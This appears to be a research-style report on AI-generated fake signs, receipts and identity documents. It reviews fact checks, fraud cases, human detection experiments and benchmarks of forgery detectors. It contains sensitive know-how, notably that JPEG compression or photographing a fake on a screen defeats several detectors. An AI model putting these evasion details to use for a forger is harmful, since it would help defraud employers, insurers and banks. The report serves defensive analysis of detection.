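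On 19 October an X user posted two pictures side by side. One came from a genuine video of a woman confronting a crowd outside a damaged supermarket in Paris. The other seemed to show her at a demonstration with a sign reading "Refugees welcome here". According to *No, la donna che si è opposta ai saccheggiatori in Francia* (2026), by the Italian fact-checker Facta, the post was meant to mock her for having once welcomed the people who were now supposedly looting the shop.

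The second picture was an altered stock photograph from London. According to Lead Stories' *Image Of Woman With 'Refugees Welcome Here' Sign* (2026), the original dates from June 2016 and shows a different woman in the same blue sweater, surrounded by the same signs. Lead Stories also found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google, OpenAI and some other companies add to their pictures. Someone had used AI to replace the woman but left the words on her sign unchanged. Better text rendering probably still helped, because an editing tool that garbled the sign would have spoiled the fake. The sign named Stand Up To Racism, a British organisation, which was a clue to the picture's origin for anyone who read it closely.

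A fake cover of the French satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, posted two days later, relied on invented words. It showed protesters shouting "Free Palestine!" along with demands for free iPhones, sneakers and Gucci. Lead Stories looked up that week's issue on the magazine's website and found a different cover (*FAKE AI-Generated Charlie Hebdo Cover On French Protests*, 2026). The real cover also joked about looting, which suggests that the fake fitted the magazine's humour well. SynthID's checking tool attributed the fake to OpenAI.

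Other fakes were not tied to a particular event. In September and October 2026, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok users shared pictures that paired a yellowed Walmart receipt from about 20 years earlier with a crisp new one to show how much prices had risen. Lead Stories' *AI-Generated Old-Price Supermarket Comparisons To Prove Inflation Do Not Add Up* (2026) concludes that many of these pictures were AI-made and exaggerated the increase. Prices had risen over those two decades, which made the false figures easier to believe.

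One pair of receipts appeared in two images, first in a man's hand in a shop aisle and a day later in a woman's hands in a modern kitchen. The items, prices, wrinkles and stains were the same, but the torn edge of the old receipt had changed shape. A viewer who saw both images might have thought two people had taken them independently. The motives seem to have been commercial. An Italian recipe page posted one version, and a TikTok account about business loans used another pair of receipts to recommend investing over saving.

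Some fakes still contain misspellings. A picture posted on 20 October 2026 compared two blobs of fluid labelled "feritle" and "non-feritle", and carried the visible sparkle icon that Google's tools add. According to Lead Stories' *Image Claiming To Show Fertility Signs Is AI-Generated* (2026), the spelling was a smaller problem than the failure to identify the fluid. The picture probably showed cervical mucus at different stages of the menstrual cycle, and a reader who took it for semen could draw a seriously wrong conclusion. The misspelling may have come from the prompt, because a generator that renders text accurately will also copy typing errors. Garbled text also helped to expose several widely shared pictures and videos of a protester dressed as the Pink Panther, according to Full Fact's *Viral imagery of Pink Panther protester in France is AI-generated* (2026).

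These cases show that people used image generators to spread false claims, but they are weak evidence of how many did. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading and that they can check. SynthID helped them confirm four of the five October fakes, counting the Pink Panther imagery as one, and one version of the receipts carried the visible Google icon. Images from open-weight models may carry no such mark, which makes AI use harder to prove. Published fact checks may therefore overstate the role of Google's and OpenAI's tools.

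### Records of fraud

Private fraud leaves a different trail, through courts, police reports and employers' accounts. Few of these records identify the tool that made the document.

OnlyFake, the underground site whose operator pleaded guilty in February 2026, is the best-documented seller of fake identity pictures. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York states in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* that the site offered driving licences for all 50 US states and passports for about 56 other countries. Customers could make the document look like a scan or like a photograph of a card on a table. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges accept such pictures as proof of a new customer's identity. The technology news site 404 Media used an OnlyFake picture to pass the identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX.

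OnlyFake may have produced many more than the 10,000 documents that prosecutors gave as a minimum for 2021 to 2024. Its operator agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. At $15 per document, the price given in Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, that would correspond to 80,000 documents. The total would be lower if many customers paid much more than $15.

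It is unclear how much of this involved AI. The operator advertised "neural networks", and Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* describes the site as AI-driven, but the prosecutors' announcement does not mention AI. Customers picked a document from a menu, typed in a name and address and uploaded a portrait. A program that fills in a fixed template could produce a document from those inputs without AI. The evidence supports counting the 10,000 documents as digital forgeries, but not as the work of image generators.

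Other records do point to AI-made documents but give no total. The Atlantic cites an OpenAI report on scammers who posed as lawyers and used an earlier image model to make a bar association membership card. Kumar reports that the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, documented a rise in 2024 in criminals using AI-generated documents to get past banks' identity checks. The same article describes fake accident photographs and receipts for insurance claims. Its specific examples of these are demonstrations posted online, such as a dent added to a picture of an undamaged bumper, and do not show that an insurer paid out.

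In a survey by Emburse, a company that sells expense-management software, 40% of US workers admitted using AI to make fake receipts (O'Bannon, 2026, *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense Receipts*). The British figure was 29%, which includes people who altered a receipt as well as those who generated one (Emburse, 2026, *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI*). Both figures count an employee who did it once the same as one who does it every week, and neither measures the money lost. Emburse also benefits if employers worry about receipts, but even if the true share were a quarter of what it found, millions of people would have done it.

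Articles about forged documents often cite the FBI's figures for AI scams, which are much broader. For 2025 the bureau recorded 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, the first time its annual report on internet crime had counted them separately. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake identity documents among the scammers' tools, together with cloned voices, false social media profiles and videos. Investment scams account for $632 million of the losses, or about 71%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some of these scams may have used forged statements or screenshots, but the total has no separate figure for fake documents.

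AI or Not, for example, cites the $893 million in losses to AI scams, then $797.9 million in losses to scammers who impersonated government officials. Most of the second sum must fall outside the AI category, because investment scams account for all but $261 million of the AI losses.

AI-related complaints also made up a small share of all reported internet crime, about 2% of cases and 4% of losses. These shares are based on the FBI's totals of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, as given by PPC Land, a marketing news site. The FBI cautions that the AI figures may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice or suspect it, and they are less likely to do so when a forged document is convincing.

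### How much generators add to older forgery

Simpler methods of faking text in images already worked well, which gives some support to people who doubt that image generators have changed much. A photograph from a 2015 rally in Canada shows a woman wearing an Amnesty International sign saying that her door was open for refugees. Full Fact's *This picture of a sign about refugees has been digitally altered* reports that someone changed "door" to "legs" and that the politician Nigel Farage was among those who shared the result. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, found the same picture circulating again during the French riots of 2023.

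In February 2025, a photograph from London seemed to show protesters with signs saying "Rapists Welcome". Schenk (2025), in *Edited Photo Shows 'Rapists Welcome' And 'Stand Up For Rapists' Signs*, found evidence of digital editing and matched the signs to genuine ones that said "Refugees Welcome". Changing one word on a flat sign is easy in an ordinary image editor.

Misinformation often uses unaltered footage. In late 2025, a story spread across Europe that immigrants were protesting against Christmas and forcing cities to cancel their markets. EBU Spotlight's *No, immigrants are not protesting Christmas or cancelling markets* found that a large majority of the posts used old footage of unrelated protests with a false description. One view is that misinformation has always been limited by how many people will look at a claim and want to believe it, rather than by the supply of pictures,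 and that these people accept crude evidence. If so, more realistic fakes would mostly replace cruder ones.

For public misinformation, this argument is fairly strong. The AI-altered sign of October 2026 served much the same purpose as the edited signs of 2015 and 2025, and a skilled user of an image editor could have made it. However, the evidence has gaps. The Christmas posts concern a single story, and the census of fact checks by Dufour and colleagues ended in November 2023, before generators could render text in images reliably. The fake receipts also suggest one way supply might matter. Accounts that profit from attention can now produce many variations with very little effort, including on subjects that would not have justified an hour's work in an image editor.

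The argument is much weaker for private fraud, because the cost of a fake is spread over so few people:

effort per viewer = time needed to make the fake ÷ number of people who see it

Faster forgery probably encourages private fakes, such as receipts, more than viral ones. If a forgery takes an hour of skilled work and 100,000 people see it, the forger spends 0.036 seconds per viewer, and cutting the hour to a minute hardly changes whether the fake is worth making. A fake receipt has one reader, so the forger spends the whole hour deceiving one person. Few employees would spend an hour forging a receipt for a $40 lunch, but many more might spend a minute. Each private fake also needs its own name, date and sum, while a viral picture can be reused for years.

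Cheaper tools have increased the scale of forgery threats before. The Atlantic recalls that the United States redesigned its banknotes in the 1990s after colour copiers and home printers became common. These machines let casual counterfeiters attempt what had previously taken skill. The article also argues that targeted fakes may be more dangerous than sensational ones, since a quick search will usually expose a false newspaper article, while a relative who receives a false bank alert may act on it without consulting anyone.

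But older forgery was already cheap, as OnlyFake's prices show, and plentiful. One man in Indianapolis produced more than 30,000 physical fake licences and other identity papers between 2019 and 2023 (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Indiana, *Indy Man Sentenced to 3 Years Probation*). *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that AI has become the most common way to fake receipts, replacing templates from disreputable websites. This is good evidence that forgers have changed tools, but it does not establish that there are more forged receipts, because some of the people who now use a generator would have used a template.

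Generators probably help fraudsters most where no template existed, such as for a bill from a small clinic or a letter that refers to the victim's own circumstances. They also help considerably where the sum at stake is too small to justify paying a forger. They are therefore likely to affect private fraud more than public misinformation, though this inference is based more on the cost of forgery than on counts of cases. An employer or insurer could test it by taking random samples of claims from before and after 2025 and checking each receipt with the business that supposedly issued it. Such a study would also catch forgeries that nobody had suspected.

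## Experiments on whether people notice the fakes

Ren and colleagues' loan study, published in October 2026, comes closest to the conditions of private fraud because its three experienced reviewers did not know they were looking at forgeries.

### Loan files with mismatched numbers

The study began with 47 genuine PDFs that banks, brokerages, employers and payroll firms had issued to Ren. AI agents turned these into 134 forged files in three packages, replacing Ren's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented applicants but leaving every amount, date and balance unchanged. The team hired reviewers through a freelance site, paid them $25 or $30 each and gave each a different package. The reviewers knew the work was for research, but their task was an ordinary loan review, which included reporting any doubts about authenticity.

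They returned 132 judgements and marked 115 files as clear. Ren compared the reasons given for the other 17 with the originals. In 14 cases (10.6% of all judgements), at least one reason matched an actual edit. Nine of these concerned an account number that differed within one file, and three concerned a taxpayer number that differed between forms. The other two concerned letters about an account that no longer matched the applicant's brokerage statement.

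In seven of the 14 cases, the reviewer also objected to the file's appearance, writing that transactions looked cropped or edited, or that the background looked inconsistent. However, the genuine statements have the same shaded bands. Reviewers marked three more files as suspicious only because of features the originals shared, such as a zero balance. These three are the closest the study comes to false alarms, since an honest applicant's file would have raised the same suspicion.

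The editing tool kept the issuers' own fonts and layouts, so the fakes had few visual flaws. The team knowingly left the mismatched numbers in, which favoured reviewers who compared numbers, but the reviewers missed most of those mismatches too.

| Mismatched numbers | Files reviewed | Files with a concern that matched an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
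| None found | 31 | 0 |

Someone who compared every number in a package would have questioned 101 of the 132 files, about three quarters. Mismatches between files were especially easy to miss, probably because a reviewer must remember a number from one document while reading another. A more careful forger could remove this clue by using the same false number throughout, but Ren and colleagues did not test this.

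The study had a small sample and no genuine files, and each reviewer saw a different package, so the results don't separate the reviewers' skill from the difficulty of their files. The researchers work for Scam.ai, which develops software for detecting forged documents and would benefit if human review looked weak. An image generator also has to draw the whole page, unlike a PDF editor, so it has more chances to make a visible mistake.

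### Receipts judged by appearance

People did better with generated receipts in *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team that also has ties to Scam.ai. Thirty online workers rated 935 generated receipts and 300 genuine ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the text of the fakes, and GPT-Image-1 drew them as photographs of printed paper. Each worker saw about 100 receipts, answered questions about typography, layout and visible flaws, and scored each receipt's realism from 1 to 5.

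Genuine receipts scored 4.47 on average and fakes 2.60. Typography was a strong cue. The workers considered the lettering realistic in 83% of the genuine receipts but 24% of the fakes. They found no visible flaws in 84% of the genuine receipts, compared with 42% of the fakes.

The workers scored each receipt instead of labelling it real or fake. The researchers decided in advance to count a score of 3 or less as a judgement of "fake", which gave a hit rate of 77.0% and a false alarm rate of 12.0%. Counting scores of 4 as well would have raised these rates to 93.1% and 30.7%. With the original cutoff, overall accuracy was 79.7%, only 4 percentage points above the 75.7% a person would have scored by calling every receipt fake, since about three quarters of them were.

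Most of the fakes probably also contained wrong sums. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the language models the team tested as detectors, flagged 97% of them for prices that did not add up to the subtotal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 86%. These figures come from the models' own readings, and they differ, so at least one model misread some receipts.

Wrong sums did not help the workers identify the fakes. Zhang and colleagues present this as a limit of human inspection, since a receipt whose items add up to $24.74 looks normal even if the printed subtotal is $24.99. However, the workers were told to judge only appearance, and they spent a median of 14 seconds on each receipt, which is hardly enough time to add up eight to ten prices. The study shows that people overlook bad arithmetic when they judge only appearance, but it did not test whether they would find it if they checked the sums.

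Appearance helped people spot fakes much less in a later test with GPT Image 2. The researchers made more than 3,000 forged receipts and forms, targeting details such as totals, dates and transaction numbers. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, people correctly identified the fakes only 50.1% of the time. They may have done worse than with the earlier receipts because the generator was newer or because the forgeries focused on a few details.

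### AI images with and without writing

Larger studies of AI images in general give widely varying results. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) is based on 287,000 judgements by about 12,500 people who played an online quiz in August 2024. The three pictures that players misjudged most often were all real. Another test, described in Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes*, had more than 50,000 participants.

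The best data on portraits come from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,667 adults each judged 10 real faces and 10 made with ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3. Accuracy was about 88% among people in their twenties and 66% among those in their sixties. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) compared everyday scenes with newsworthy subjects such as wars, disasters and political events.

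Only one of these experiments allows a direct comparison between pictures of writing and other pictures. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people the kinds of pictures that appear in consumer and insurance disputes. Each person judged 10 real photographs and 10 fakes from a pool made by six generators. The pictures fell into ten categories, including damaged cars, spoiled food, and receipts and lists.

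The table also includes the students whom Yang and colleagues tested on notices, receipts, chat windows and similar pictures.

| Study and type of image | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, portraits | 84.7% | 14.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, receipts | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| Kellogg Insight, general images | 76% | 26% |
| Roca and colleagues, general images | 63% | about 40% |
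| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, everyday scenes | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, newsworthy subjects | 39.6% | 20.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, text-rich images | 60.2% | 35.8% |
| Tan and colleagues, all categories | 65.4% | 35.8% |
| Tan and colleagues, receipts and lists | 70.9% | 51.3% |

Comparing studies reveals little about how writing in an image affects detection, because the generators, participants and instructions also differed. Within the experiment by Tan and colleagues, writing seems to have made people more suspicious but no better at telling real images from fakes. Participants called about half of the real receipts fake, a far higher share than in any other category. They also caught a slightly higher share of the fake receipts than of fakes overall, but that difference could be due to chance. The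 share of fakes called fake exceeded the share of real images called fake by 19.6 points for receipts, the smallest gap of the ten categories, compared with 29.6 points overall.

The experiment included only 20 real receipts and lists, so a few odd-looking ones could have raised the false alarm rate. Participants wrote 98% of their comments in Chinese, and some may have been unfamiliar with the format of foreign receipts.

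Their comments suggest another reason. People who rejected real receipts objected that creased and blurred parts did not join up, that the paper was warped or that the text was badly aligned. Receipts on thermal paper often look like this, so a reviewer who has learned to look for flaws will find them on real receipts too. Such marks of handling made genuine receipts look fake here, although Yang and colleagues had described them as making fakes more credible.

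Visual flaws also depend heavily on the generator. Participants caught 93.0% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro. The same people called 35.8% of real pictures fake, so they had some ability to recognise the Gemini fakes, but not much. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% as no better than chance, which they put at 50%, but the 35.8% is a fairer baseline.

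Longer inspection did not seem to help. The fastest fifth of answers were 72.0% correct, compared with 60.6% for the slowest fifth, which took a median of about two minutes. Participants probably spent longer on hard pictures, so this doesn't mean that looking carefully makes people less accurate. They also couldn't enlarge the images.

Some participants judged a picture by what it showed instead of how it looked. One correctly called a picture of burnt toast next to freshly diced tomatoes fake, reasoning that nobody would serve the two together. Another asked what drink could cost as much as the picture showed.

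Experienced checkers may overestimate how well they spot fakes. *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, quotes a practitioner who had "yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me". But any receipt that did fool the practitioner would have passed as genuine, so the practitioner cannot tell from experience how many got through.

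### Three ways to check one receipt

None of these experiments had the same people check the same fakes first by appearance and then by content, so the case for checking content is partly indirect. The case is still strong, as an invented example shows. An employee claims a dinner as an expense with a photograph of a receipt from the Marlow Street Grill, dated Monday, 14 April 2026. A crease runs through the restaurant's name, and some of the letters beside it are blurred.

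| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2 soups at $7.50 | $15.00 |
| 2 grilled trout at $21.00 | $42.00 |
| 1 mineral water | $6.00 |
| Subtotal | $68.00 |
| Tax at 8% | $5.44 |
| Total | $73.44 |

*Checking the appearance* means enlarging the picture and examining the letters, paper edges and shadows. The blurred letters could come from a generator, or from a receipt that spent a week in a pocket. Perfectly sharp print wouldn't show whether the receipt was real either. The reviewer can only form an impression, which may be unfair to an honest colleague, and a better generator would remove even the genuine clues.

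*Checking for consistency* gives more definite evidence. The items add up to $63.00, but the subtotal is $68.00. The tax and total are correct for $68.00, so the error is in the subtotal or the list of items. The date is also wrong, because 14 April 2026 was a Tuesday. The reviewer can then compare the receipt with other records, such as the employee's travel bookings and company card statement.

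A mismatch is reason to ask about a document, but not enough to accuse someone of faking it. The restaurant might have added a $5 cover charge without listing it, and its till might be set to the wrong weekday. Ren and colleagues point out that honest loan applicants can also have several accounts or a recent change of address. They did not measure how often consistency checks would wrongly flag genuine documents.

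A forger can also correct these mistakes beforehand to make the receipt internally consistent, but matching outside records is harder. A dishonest employee knows the travel dates but cannot add a payment to the card statement that the bank sends to the employer. Comparing receipts with the statement doesn't help with cash payments, which leave no entry.

To *ask the issuer*, the reviewer first finds the restaurant's telephone number independently, since a forger could have printed an accomplice's number on the receipt. The reviewer then calls, gives the date and transaction number, and asks for the total. If the restaurant's records show $31.50 for that transaction, the claim is wrong. For official notices, Wu and colleagues similarly advise organisations to check the document's number and the underlying record with the issuer through a secure channel, and not to treat a logo, seal or reference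 number in the picture as proof.

A call to the restaurant may not settle the matter, because it may have closed or its staff may refuse to discuss a customer's bill. Calling about every lunch would also cost more than it saved. An employer could call only about large claims, those with unexplained mismatches and a small random sample. Even simpler checks take time. ICAEW quotes an adviser who calls logic "a key tool" but adds that staff must have time to think about what they are approving.

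## Benchmarks of automatic detectors on images full of text

Calling the issuer about every receipt is impractical, so an office may want software to pick out which ones to check. A detector is a program that gives each image a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for images that look more like fakes. It labels every image that scores above a threshold, commonly 0.5, as fake. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

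### What detectors look for

Most detectors look for traces of how software made a picture and ignore what the picture shows. Many generators leave regular patterns among neighbouring pixels when they expand a compressed version of the picture. NPR, short for neighbouring pixel relationships, looks for these patterns. Frequency detectors such as FreqNet and SPAI separate an image into broad shading (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies), because generators and cameras produce different mixtures of the two.

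Other detectors reuse a large vision model such as CLIP, trained on huge numbers of pictures for a different purpose. The vision model turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a small added program learns which features distinguish fakes. Users can also ask a general AI model whether a picture is real. Watermark detectors instead look for a signal that the generator's developer deliberately added.

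Lettering causes trouble mainly for detectors that rely on pixels and frequencies. Letters have sharp edges, so a page of print is full of fine detail in the same frequency range as the traces that image generators leave. Blank paper is difficult because it has too little detail. Gardella (2025), in *Scanned documents forensics*, explains that scanners often record a white background as pure white, which removes the faint random noise that some forensic tools compare between regions. People also tend to save good scans in formats that leave no compression traces, so tools that look for such traces have nothing to examine.

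### The TextFake results

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues published TextFake, a benchmark of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated text-rich images in 28 languages. They matched the two halves by topic and type, with about 80% screenshots and 20% paper documents in each. Without this matching, a detector could have scored well by, for example, treating every news page as fake. They also re-saved all the files as JPEGs at 99% quality so that detectors could not use the file format to identify fakes.

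The team tested 14 specialised detectors and three general AI models without training any of them on the new images. This table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Main method | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPL | Vision-model features | 79.3% | 76.2% | 17.5% |
| SPAI | Frequencies | 66.3% | 45.4% | 12.7% |
| DFFreq | Frequencies | 66.0% | 32.5% | 0.4% |
| NPR | Neighbouring pixels | 62.1% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
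| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General AI model | 74.3% | 50.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General AI model | 74.3% | 55.1% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | General AI model | 67.6% | 37.8% | 2.6% |

Zhang and colleagues list Gemini's accuracy as 77.9%, but that does not fit its other scores. Gemini correctly identified 93.4% of the real images and 55.1% of the fakes, which would give an accuracy of 74.3% with equal numbers of each. For an accuracy of 77.9%, about 60% of the images would have to be real. The table therefore uses 74.3%, which removes Gemini's apparent lead over Claude.

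No method reached 80% accuracy on TextFake, where guessing would score 50%. For a group of representative detectors, which Zhang and colleagues do not name, average accuracy fell from 86.7% on GenImage, a benchmark of ordinary pictures, to 51.8% on TextFake. All 14 specialised detectors averaged about 59% on TextFake, so the drop for the whole field may be smaller. Most of the 14 failed by classifying nearly every image as real.

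GenImage also contains pictures from older generators, so the drop alone does not show that text is the problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared two sets of GPT Image 2 fakes, one from TextFake and one of ordinary scenes without visible text. Every detector caught a larger share of the ordinary scenes. FreqNet caught 90.3% of these and 26.8% of the text-rich images, while GPT-5.4 caught 93.3% and 37.8%. Even GAPL fell from 95.7% to 76.2%.

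This comparison rules out the generator as the cause, but it includes no false alarm rates for real photographs of ordinary scenes. A detector that is more likely to label any photograph fake would show the same pattern.

### How much the lettering matters

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Beyond Natural Images*. They took 545 photographs of documents and 545 ordinary photographs, had the same generators redraw both sets, and set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the real images. DDA, the strongest of the six detectors, caught 72.7% of the fakes of ordinary photographs and 59.4% of the fake documents. B-Free caught 65.3% and 51.5%. Two weak detectors caught slightly more of the fake documents than of the other fakes, but less than a fifth of either set.

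Fu and colleagues also calculated the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real image, so 50% is no better than guessing. The average AUC was about 77% for ordinary photographs and 70% for documents. Documents are therefore harder for detectors, but by much less than the TextFake results suggest.

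The two teams seem to disagree about whether more text makes detection harder. Zhang and colleagues describe a "Text Density Curse". On TextFake, the texture-based detector Gram-Net was 88.6% accurate on the tenth of images with the least text, 45.2% on images with a medium amount, and 45.6% on the tenth with the most.

However, they did not report how many images in each group were real, and an uneven mixture could explain most of this drop. Gram-Net recognises 97.3% of real images but only 9.6% of fakes, so it does well on any group that is mostly real. If 90% of the images with the least text were real, and 41% of those with a medium amount, Gram-Net would score 88.5% and 45.6% even if text had no effect on it. For ResNet50, CNNDetection and DFFreq, the scores calculated from the same two percentages are also within 1.5 points of the published ones. GAPL, the only detector that did not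 get worse with more text, is almost equally good at recognising real images and fakes, so the mixture would hardly affect its score.

Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting matching regions, from blank paper to dense text, out of 300 real documents and their generated versions. Dense text lowered the scores of real and fake regions alike, so the same curse seemed to appear at the usual threshold of 0.5, where B-Free's hit rate fell from 55.0% on regions without text to 44.8% on the densest ones. When the team reset the threshold for each level of density, again allowing 5% false alarms, the hit rate rose with density, from 42.7% to 58.5%. Four of the five detectors improved in this way.

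Text seems to contain more evidence of forgery than blank paper does, but detectors designed for photographs apply the wrong threshold to it. Many of these detectors also examine only the centre of an image, which may be mostly blank on a form or receipt.

The threshold is comparatively easy to fix. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 detectors locate edited areas in documents that people had altered with older tools. Many gave edited pixels higher scores than unedited ones but, at the default threshold, marked almost none of them as forged. In representative cases, choosing a new threshold with 10 sample images closed 39% to 55% of the gap between the default result and the best possible one. An insurer could do this with a few of its own files, though it would need to know which were forged.

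It is less clear whether better spelling makes fakes harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues ran character-recognition software on the pictures, and it could read 70.0% of the requested names and numbers in those from GPT Image 2 and 41.8% in those from Qwen-Image-2. GAPL and Claude were both less accurate on GPT Image 2 (79.3% and 74.3%) than on Qwen-Image-2 (86.5% and 95.2%). But DFFreq did worst on Seedream 5 Lite, which came second for spelling. The study covered only four generators, which differ in much more than spelling.

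### Why TextRich ranks the detectors differently

TextRich, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, contains 12,095 posters, charts, receipts, tables and screenshots, about half of them made by GPT Image 2. The team tested five specialised detectors on it. Zhang and colleagues had also tested all five, and one did far better on TextRich than on TextFake.

| Detector | Accuracy on TextFake | Accuracy on TextRich | Hit rate on TextFake | Hit rate on TextRich |
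|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 62.1% | 89.0% | 24.7% | 81.2% |
| FreqNet | 60.4% | 57.5% | 26.8% | 16.7% |
| SPAI | 66.3% | 54.6% | 45.4% | 14.1% |
| CNNDetection | 54.2% | 55.1% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| UnivFD (CLIP features) | 61.9% | 50.3% | 52.0% | 7.9% |

The file format most likely explains NPR's result. The fakes in TextRich are PNG files, which preserve every pixel as the generator produced it. NPR depends on tiny differences between neighbouring pixels, and JPEG discards such fine detail to save space. When Wang and colleagues compressed the images to JPEG at 65% quality, NPR's hit rate dropped to almost zero in all six categories. TextFake's compression was much milder, but Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which even JPEG at 95% quality reduced many detectors to nearly 50% accuracy.

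The format may have helped NPR in another way. Some of the real images in TextRich were already JPEGs, and Wang and colleagues did not convert everything to one format for the main test, so NPR could have separated some images by how they were saved rather than by any trace of a generator. Testing NPR on TextRich with every image saved again as a high-quality JPEG would show how much of the 89% remains.

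Both benchmarks resemble real situations. An employee who uploads a receipt straight from an image generator may submit an untouched PNG, which NPR might catch. Social media sites usually compress pictures, so NPR would probably miss a fake that had been shared there. NPR also missed nearly all the fake tables, even as PNGs. The general AI model Qwen3.5-27B did little better on tables, catching 6.9% of the fakes, although it was 90.2% accurate on receipts.

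The accuracy of GAPL, the best detector in TextFake, fell from 79.3% to 57.1% after stronger JPEG compression, and to 49.9% after the team added moiré, the rippled pattern that appears when someone photographs a screen. A forger can produce moiré just by photographing a fake on a laptop screen, which also provides an innocent explanation for the poor image quality.

### Edits to a single number

A forger may need to generate only part of a page. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to change one number or date in each of 4,061 genuine receipts and forms, at about one cent per edit. In one receipt, 27,500.00 became 15,710.64. They pasted only the altered field back into the original, so about 99% of a typical image remained untouched.

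TruFor, a general forgery detector, had an AUC of 75.1% on these images. DocTamper, a detector trained on conventionally edited documents, had an AUC of 56.3%, compared with 98% on its own test images. GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which is close to guessing. Many of the edits changed a telephone number or an address, so they created no arithmetic errors for GPT-4o to detect.

TruFor was better at locating the edit than at judging the whole document, and its map of suspicious pixels reached an AUC of 91.6%. A reviewer could use the map to decide which number to confirm with the issuer, even when the overall verdict is unreliable. One author works for the detection company Scam.ai. The team did not test whether training detectors on its images would help.

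### Training on documents

Fu and colleagues tested three versions of one detector on fake documents from 13 generators and editing tools. The version trained on ordinary photographs, which examined the centre of each image, was 69.5% accurate. Examining the area with the densest text instead raised accuracy to 79.1%, and training on documents raised it to 85.3%. The best existing detector they tested, PROBE, reached 70.2%. On documents from GPT Image 2, the three versions scored 49.4%, 59.7% and 83.9%.

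The gains did not extend to every kind of document. The training set consisted of photographed documents, and the final version scored only 50.0% on digital files, such as electronic forms, edited with Nano Banana 2. On digital files edited with Qwen, training on documents lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 65.6%.

Detectors also become less accurate when fakes come from new forgery tools. In *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, Qu, Zhong and colleagues collected 793,731 fakes covering 108 types of text image. They trained detectors to decide whether an image was real, fully generated or partly edited, so guessing would score about 33%. Their detector, DS-Net, scored 93.2% on fakes like those in its training set and 94.0% on new types of image. Its score fell to 80.8% on fakes from new generators and 61.7% on fakes that people had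 made with four commercial apps.

This suggests that detectors learn the traits of particular generators more than any general sign of forgery. A company that buys a detector would have to keep retraining it, or pay someone else to, as forgers change tools.

Much larger training sets may help. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, describes a detector trained on 12.5 million images, including more than 2 million private documents. The detector averaged 87.4% accuracy on document benchmarks. It also did well on pictures from GPT Image 2, but that test had only 71 images. The test's description mentions no real images, and without them a test can measure how many fakes a detector catches but not how often it mistakes real images for fakes.

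### What a flagged image means

Half the images in these benchmarks are usually fake. In an office that processes ordinary claims, the share is probably far lower, and this changes what a detector's warning means:

share of flagged images that are fake = (hit rate × share of fakes) ÷ (hit rate × share of fakes + false alarm rate × share of genuine images)

If an insurer used GAPL, the most accurate detector in TextFake, to check 10,000 images, 100 of them fake, it would catch about 76 of the fakes (76.2%) and wrongly flag about 1,733 of the 9,900 genuine images (17.5%). Only about 4% of the flagged images would be fake. If half of the images were fake, as might happen among images investigators already suspected, about 81% of the flagged images would be fake.

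A detector's warnings can be more trustworthy than those of a more accurate detector. DFFreq was only 66.0% accurate on TextFake, but it flagged just 0.4% of the real images as fake.

| Share of images that are fake | Flagged by GAPL: share that are fake | Flagged by DFFreq: share that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 81% | 99% |

DFFreq rarely flags an image, so its warnings are more reliable, but it would miss about two thirds of the fakes. Its false alarm rate also did not stay low when Zhang and colleagues added moiré to the images. DFFreq then flagged about 81% of the real ones, so an office whose customers photograph their screens could not rely on the rates in the table.

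Even GAPL's warnings could help the insurer decide which documents to check. If it called the issuers of the 1,809 flagged documents, it could find about three quarters of the forgeries with less than a fifth of the calls needed to check every document. Rejecting the flagged claims automatically would turn down about 23 honest customers for every forger.

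## How provenance signatures work and what they can prove

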